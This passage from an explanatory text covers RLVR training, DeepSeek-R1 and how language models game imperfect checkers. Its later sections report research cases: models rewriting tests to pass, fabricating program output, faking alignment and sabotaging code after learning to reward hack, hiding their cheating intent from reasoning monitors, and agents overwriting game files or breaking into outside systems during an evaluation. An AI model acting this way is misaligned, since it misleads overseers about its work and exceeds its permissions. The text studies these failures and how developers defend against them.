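Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising an accepted attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The Diplomacy agents had a similar penalty to keep them close to human play. DeepSeek used a tiny penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to its starting point.

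### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The team skipped that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for using the tags correctly.

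According to the paper's supplement, the problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. That is close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The training took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, which excludes the far larger cost of training the base model.

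The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human contestant's score. On the hardest of five difficulty levels in another set of math problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

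The model's solutions also became much longer. It began to check its work and abandon failing approaches for others, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. It was given no examples of this behaviour during the reinforcement learning. Some of the extra length may come from the training algorithm, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a bias towards ever longer wrong answers to the way GRPO adjusts for length, and proposes a version that removes both that adjustment and the division by the standard deviation. With that version, the advantages in the example of eight attempts would be +0.75 and −0.25.

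R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak outside the subjects it had practised. DeepSeek added worked examples, ordinary writing tasks and a second stage of reinforcement learning to train the released model, DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, at 79.8%, but much higher on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, with 87.6% compared with 24.7%. R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training, so memorised answers can't explain most of its skill.

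Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to score the reasoning problems, although a reward model could have scored far more kinds of work. A reward model is a neural network that learns to grade outputs, typically from people's judgements. They had found that models exploit such networks during long training, and retraining the network to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. They had no fixed rule for R1's general helpfulness, so they used a reward model for it, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps led to reward gaming.

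They also tried a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. This could have eased credit assignment, but they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. The model being trained could also game the grader.

### What AlphaZero had that the language model lacked

AlphaZero started from random play. A language model that started from random text would almost never write a correct solution, so it would almost never receive a reward. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, explained this in terms of information. Suppose a model has to complete "The sky is" and gives equal probability to 100,000 tokens. Being told that the answer is "blue" provides log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. If the model instead guesses and learns only whether it was right, one guess provides on average

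H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. For p = 1/100,000 this is about 0.00018 bits. It reaches its maximum of one bit when half the guesses succeed. Jang replied that AlphaGo's great advantage was that it never had to start from a success rate of zero.

Human text solves this problem for language models. DeepSeek-V3 Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and could already solve about one AIME problem in six. Its training text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some reasoning habits from them. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two smaller models failed to improve on AIME, and their longer solutions became repetitive. In a later run, a different seven-billion-parameter model, released before the first reasoning models, reached 22.3%. The starting model therefore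 doesn't have to be large, but it does have to be good enough to succeed sometimes.

The language model also has no opponent to make its task harder as it improves, as a program does in self-play. With a fixed set of problems, those that were useful at first become too easy, and the model may never solve the hardest ones. GRPO's advantages are zero in both cases. Developers therefore have to build in a way to adjust the difficulty. AlphaProof's scheduler, for example, favoured statements that AlphaProof proved only some of the time.

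AlphaZero's search produced a separate training target for every move, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Karpathy compares this to sucking supervision through a straw. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. As in the plain policy-gradient method for games, a successful attempt reinforces its mistakes along with its good steps.

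An estimate of how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed would help, as it did in Go, but it is hard to learn. According to the supplement, later parts of a long chain of thought often revise or contradict earlier ones. A wrong equation halfway through might lead to a wrong answer or be corrected a page later, so it is hard to predict the result from the text so far.

### Why tree search did not carry over

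DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero's method more closely. It had a model divide its solutions into steps, used a value network to guide a search over those steps, and trained both the model and the value network on the solutions the search found. The search could improve answers with a value network trained in advance, but DeepSeek couldn't get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model.

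The supplement gives two reasons the search failed. First, the number of possible continuations grows far faster than in chess, and limiting how many the search considered at each point could leave it stuck on a mediocre approach. Second, the value network guided every step, so its errors affected everything the search produced, and it was hard to train one that was precise enough. DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't show the method can't work.

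Continuations don't repeat, which makes visit counts nearly useless, and Jang also suspects on the podcast that PUCT, AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves, would be too greedy for reasoning. It might favour statements that are obviously correct but bring the solution no closer. In Go, the legal moves limit the breadth of the search, and a dependable win estimate lets it stop early. Lean also narrowed AlphaProof's search by discarding invalid tactics. Jang thinks that looking ahead could return in some other form, and that it suits mathematics, where a solver can back up and compare paths, better than business negotiation.

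A long chain of thought may partly replace search, since the model can try an approach, reject it and start another within one solution. Making more independent attempts is much less effective. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, from 9.3% to 13.4% on the 2024 AIME. R1 solved 79.8% with one attempt per problem. Within a single solution, a model can use everything it has written so far, including its mistakes, but it starts each independent attempt from scratch.

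### Verifier's law

Wei generalises from results like these to a "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
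- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The checker's verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The score can rank solutions and not only pass or fail them.

People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key does this for a mathematics problem, and a good set of tests does it for a program. Other tasks remain hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

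DeepSeek's experience fits the law well. The company made large gains in mathematics and contest programming, where answers were easy to check. It made little progress in software engineering, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the long time needed to evaluate each attempt. It had no reliable reward for writing, so it relied mainly on human-made examples there.

Later results also support it, including the 2026 proofs on Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP. A proof is either valid or invalid, so the fifth condition seems helpful rather than necessary. Because RLVR's contribution to these proofs is unknown, they are better evidence of AI's progress on checkable problems than of what caused that progress.

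Wei supports the law by citing the many AI benchmarks that models have solved, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Wei also observes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the solved benchmarks were mostly verifiable to begin with. Nobody has a comparable record for tasks that are hard to verify. Nim also poses a problem for the law. Its result is trivial to check, but an AlphaZero-style program still failed to learn the game with seven heaps, so being able to score attempts does not guarantee that a network can learn from the scores.

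The conditions also don't distinguish a checker that is accurate on ordinary answers from one that stays accurate when training rewards answers that exploit its mistakes. The test of Sakana's GPU programs, for example, was fast and gave a continuous score, but the search still produced programs that passed without doing the work. Wei's fourth condition comes closest to covering this, but how well a checker's verdict tracks quality depends on which answers it is given, and training changes those answers. A reward model is also fast and gives a continuous score, but DeepSeek avoided using one for reasoning because the policy would learn to exploit it. The law needs a sixth condition, that the checker be hard to exploit, since a wrong answer it accepts earns the same reward as a right one.

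### New ability or more reliable ability

AlphaGo Zero found moves that no human had taught it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does anything comparable, because the base model might already have been able to write every solution that the trained model writes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

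| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.05% | 45% | 56% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better at small k, but base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at choosing solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

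Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but guessing probably does not explain most of the base models' successes. It is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

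*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to judging models by their answers alone and introduces a version of pass@k that also takes the chain of thought into account. It argues that RLVR promotes correct reasoning by this measure, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

A more direct reply came in June 2026 from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, which followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain in the overall score. Restricting training to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. The base model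 might still have solved the failed problems with more attempts, so "new" here means beyond what it could solve in a practical number of attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes much of the trouble to forgetting. It recommends separating three goals: preserving rare correct solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. It argues that ordinary RLVR mainly strengthens reliable solutions. Most of the benefit of its own method came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

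Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, agree with Yue and colleagues, but the paper's results are mixed. They followed a model with about one billion parameters through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, instead of falling. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity were no better at detecting planted reasoning errors at the end of training than at the start, and Bangera and Gupta infer that the model's reasoning had not changed. But with a gain of only three points, there was little change to detect, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that improve as much as R1-Zero did.

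*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) partly reconciles the two positions by arguing that making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can produce what anyone testing it would call a new ability. If a solution needs n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, the whole solution succeeds with probability qⁿ. With 20 steps and q = 0.5, that is about one in a million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises q to 0.9, the model succeeds about 12% of the time.

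*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence that skill at combining steps carries over to longer problems. It trained models on problems made by combining two existing ones, then tested them on combinations of three. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems alone, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show what the base models could have done with hundreds of tries.

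Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, seems to widen the model's range more dependably than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that it adds reasoning patterns the model previously lacked. In DeepSeek's supplement, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, while a model of the same size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. But R1 is a larger model that was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning, so distilling from it requires that training first.

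*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect depends on how close a task is to the base model's limit. RLVR mostly improves reliability on tasks the model can already do, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical support for such a limit, a proof that in many cases reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers. On present evidence, RLVR can extend the range of tasks a model can do by building on what it learned from human text, but careless training can narrow that range.

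How much pass@256 matters to a user depends on whether they have a checker. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful if a program can pick out the right answer. Someone who wants legal advice or an essay has no such program and will probably read one answer, so first-try reliability matters most. RLVR improves first-try reliability, but it needs a checker during training, and legal advice and essays don't have one.

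## How language models game their checkers

When a checker accepts a wrong answer, training treats it as a right one. If the checker accepts two of eight attempts at a problem and one of those two is wrong, GRPO gives both the same advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

Over thousands of updates, false positives can come to dominate the model's answers or almost disappear. The outcome depends partly on how often the model produces them, since a wrong answer that the checker accepts is rewarded twice as often as the right one if it turns up twice as often. It also depends on the other training problems, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. If a bad habit is rewarded on one problem but fails on twenty others, training on those twenty will usually make the habit less likely everywhere.

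### When false positives grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out a condition for growth. They divide a model's answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. On average, training increases q when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

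Here s_G is the change in the model's parameters that most increases the probability of a correct answer, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding changes for the other two groups. The dot product of two changes is positive when they point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also moves the model towards the accepted errors, and negative if it moves the model away from them. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because common errors supply more of the training signal. False positives that are already common therefore tend to become more common. They become rarer only when the first term is negative and large enough to outweigh the second.

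The reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts, so it can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the share of answers accepted goes from 25% to 80%, while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, goes from 50% to 90%. The reward more than triples, but correct answers drop from 12.5% to 8% of all answers. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness improved throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%.

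The same pattern appeared in a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this easy by first training the model on examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the checker accepted.

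Moya and colleagues also proved that such errors cannot be detected from the training record alone. If two tasks had the same checker but some accepted answers were wrong in only one of them, the prompts, answers, verdicts and updates would still be the same in both. An alarm based on that record would therefore go off equally often in both tasks. Finding the errors takes information from outside the checker, such as a person's review of the answers.

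### Listing the examples in place of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive of this kind in several widely used models. Each puzzle in the study describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

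A simple checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the given directions. The answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes this check, although it doesn't explain the directions or predict where any other train would go. Some models gave such lists openly, while others wrote something that looked like a rule but named particular cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

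To catch these answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars but left their colours and other properties alone. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, and the table covers the two hardest levels.

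| Model | Shortcuts, medium (of 250) | Shortcuts, hard (of 250) | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |
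| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the benchmark. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computation for reasoning, but it also solved more puzzles properly. Helff and colleagues suggest that models list examples when they cannot find the rule. GPT-5 nano, which solved almost none of the hard puzzles, listed examples in 74% of them.

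The paper attributes the shortcuts to RLVR, since no model trained without it took any. Its results only partly support this. Both OLMo-3 models had RLVR and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13 across all four levels, so the amount of training may matter. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, so the researchers had to presume which of them had RLVR.

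A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the simple checker and the other by the checker that renames the trains. The first copy's scores on both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the simple checker kept rising while its score on the renaming checker levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The second copy showed no such gap. There was only one run of each kind, but everything except the checker was the same.

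### The case that noisy checkers are good enough

Researchers disagree about how much harm an imperfect checker does. Some argue that training tolerates a great deal of error and that any gaming comes from the original model. *Rate or Fate?* gives a theoretical reason, based on the quantity

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

J is the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero, but the model learns to give wrong answers if J is below zero. Experiments on programming problems with artificial noise found this boundary at zero, as the theory predicts.

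In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. With a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts, so passes became failures and vice versa. They then evaluated the trained model with the correct tests.

| Groups reversed | Loss compared with clean training |
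|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | less than 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | substantial |

These are averages over a few runs, and at 20% noise the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly three points. Training tolerates reversed groups because the average push still points the right way. Reversing a group reverses all its advantages, so with a fifth of the groups reversed, the average push is 80% − 20% = 60% of the normal one. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891.

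Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong answer earned a reward reliably. They point out that this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. Another of their experiments came closer, using a language model to predict the test results instead of running the code. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter judge.

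### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the response. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, which started at 20.6% accuracy, using checkers with different faults:

| Fault in the checker | Accuracy after training |
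|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two words did such different damage because they usually appear in different kinds of responses. A response that opens with "Certainly" usually goes on to work out the sum, so the model learned to add the word and still did the arithmetic. But soon nearly every response earned the reward, and the model had nothing more to learn from. Since "python" usually appears in responses with computer code, the model wrote code too. It could not run the code, so it made up the output and gave that as its answer.

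The researchers then tried many three-word phrases, measuring how often the model used each one before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Two phrases were associated with worse responses to about the same degree. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%, with the model repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and rewarding it did almost no harm because the phrase disappeared as the model learned to add. This fits Moya and colleagues' condition that errors must be common enough to outweigh the effect of correct answers.

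A low error rate therefore doesn't make a checker safe. A checker that rewards a rare phrase makes few mistakes at the start of training and has a J close to 1. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. It made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to guess too high or too low.

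Systematically rejecting right answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. An OLMo model kept writing in English but added repeated words that confused the language detector.

Checkers also make errors when the answer key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct answers with mistakes that the model tends to make. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong. Some of the replacements turned out to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that differences in the type of error explain most of the apparent contradictions between studies.

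The evidence on both sides calls for caution, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a popular mathematics benchmark with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. It could also reproduce more than half of the benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of each, so they were probably in its training data. Its improvement on that benchmark is poor evidence that a noisy checker works.

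### Inherited or amplified

In *Countdown-Code*, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives a file for its solution and the file that tests that solution. It can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test to always pass. When eight models were trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

They then gave the other six about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the test, but 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated. Two Qwen models that had not cheated before now did so in 80% to 90% of their attempts at the peak of training. Llama 3.1 8B still did not. The models first saw cheating in the examples, but reinforcement learning turned it from a rare behaviour into the usual one.

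Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for the same growth when nobody had planted the faults in the tests. A common set of Python problems has about three tests per problem, which some wrong programs pass. A later project added about 100 extra tests for each problem. Zhang trained one group of models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on the original tests and another group of the same size range on the extra ones. Everything else was the same, and Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance.

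In the main experiment, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. The two groups finished only 0.20 points apart on new problems scored with the extra tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training and did not grow in a run twice as long. The models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes without causing new ones.

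This is surprising because the training often reinforced only programs that were probably wrong. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests. Zhang examined 2,821 of these programs and confirmed real bugs in 48%, but many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for why cheating grew in one study but not the other. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's error rate.

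Suppose a checker wrongly accepts the answer 97. If it does so on only one of 64 problems, the other 63 penalise that answer, and the network learns to avoid it. If it does so on all 64, every problem rewards it. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. In another test, without GRPO, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

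In Zhang's experiment, each wrong program passes the weak tests of one problem, whereas in *Countdown-Code* rewriting the test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why the results differ, but they tested the idea only on a network of about 100,000 parameters, not on a real language model. In some of their settings, the outcome also depended on the size of the training steps. Still, their explanation fits the evidence better than either account alone. If it is right, the most dangerous faults in a checker are probably those that let a model practise the same trick on every problem.

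### A checker that covers half the task

A checker can also make no mistakes and still reward bad work. Developers train models to follow instructions by adding requirements that a program can check, such as the number of words or the use of a certain letter. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked at what happens to the rest of the answer. When they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, its answer scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When they added that the response must contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The checker gave this response full marks, but the response scored 2.00 for quality.

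They also trained five versions of smaller models on such requirements. The average share of requirements met rose from 27% to 45%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Other language models scored the quality, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the scores fell in all five versions. The checker measured the requirements correctly, but the training did not consider whether the response answered the question.

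### Cases from the large AI developers

Researchers at Anthropic found that learning to game a checker can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it on tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its training and sabotage code, including the study's own code.

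Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this spread, even though the model still cheated. So the harm seems to come less from the exploit than from the model learning to do something it treats as forbidden. If so, the wrong programs in Zhang's study may be less of a risk, since they look like honest attempts, but Zhang did not test this. In the Anthropic experiment, the model was given the cheats, so the results don't show how often a model would discover them without help.

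Developers can look for gaming in a model's written reasoning, where models often mention the shortcuts they take, but training against those mentions can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

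An agent with access to a computer can sometimes act outside its task, as the chess-playing models did when they overwrote the game's files. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

### Testing and repairing checkers

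Developers can test a checker before they train a model on it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers designed to exploit common programming mistakes and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers. A mathematics checker that took the first number in a response as the answer accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero. The rate for code fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text as a result, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

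The zero applies only to the generated cases, and a trained model may find others. But the faulty checkers were easy to exploit. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed set of responses took at most two tries to find an error that the mathematics checker would reward.

Stricter checkers can also reject correct answers. Ray found that a stricter mathematics checker removed the false positives of an existing one but could read fewer answer formats. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing wrongly rejected answers raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. That difference is small compared with the collapses that exploitable false positives can cause, so a developer who has to choose should usually prefer the stricter checker.

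Hidden tests help most when developers know where to add them. Before training, Zhang had the original model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. On problems where this happened, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of all false positives. But when Zhang replaced all the tests, this mainly made the training score more accurate and hardly improved the models.

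Li and colleagues' results suggest first repairing the checker errors that recur across many problems. They compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from a checker. Accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the error shared by all the problems than after removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher with larger training steps. The checker's own score was at least 97% after either repair, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

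Another approach is to use a reliable but expensive checker some of the time. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on one step in ten avoided most of the harm from rewarding "Certainly", but preventing the collapse from rewarding "python" required one on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

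Moya and colleagues instead audited accepted answers, checking whether each was really correct, and added a correction to training that made the wrong ones less likely. They adjusted the correction so it would not lower the overall rate of accepted answers. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised the final share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing only a quarter of them still gave 95.2%. The effect is large for a modest number of audits, but the task had a single, obvious cheat. A quarter of the answers would also be far too many for people to check in a training run with millions of attempts.

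Good examples can supply some of the missing information. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds human demonstrations to the checker's reward. On the *Countdown-Code* task, the resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward and cheated very little, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheats. Yoon and colleagues gave a small bonus to responses that the original model rated about as natural for the request without the added requirements as with them. Quality stayed at 4.59, and the share of requirements met rose to 35%, compared with 45% from training on the checker alone.

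Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The experiments with perfect checkers and audits also used tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can work out the true answer with very little computation. On tasks without such a program, a person or another model must do each audit, and their judgement may be wrong.

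## Training on quality that only a judge can score

No program can settle whether an essay is persuasive, whether advice suits the person asking, or whether a research report weighs its evidence fairly. Someone has to read the text and judge it, and informed readers may disagree. People cannot read every attempt in a training run, so developers have a model judge the attempts instead and use its score as the reward.

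### From human comparisons to a reward

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each a consistent mark. The standard method therefore starts with comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and chooses one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices. The usual formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

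P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. A lead of 3 points raises this to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices annotators actually made. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

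Developers then train the policy to increase

average of r(answer) − λ · KL

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, like the penalty in GRPO, and λ sets its size. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy) over answers written by the new policy. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from that range.

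### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a policy too far against a reward model. They used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, because having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and took the gold model's score as the true quality.

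They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling involves no training of the policy, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other way was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of KL, and quality measured from the starting policy's level, the true quality followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

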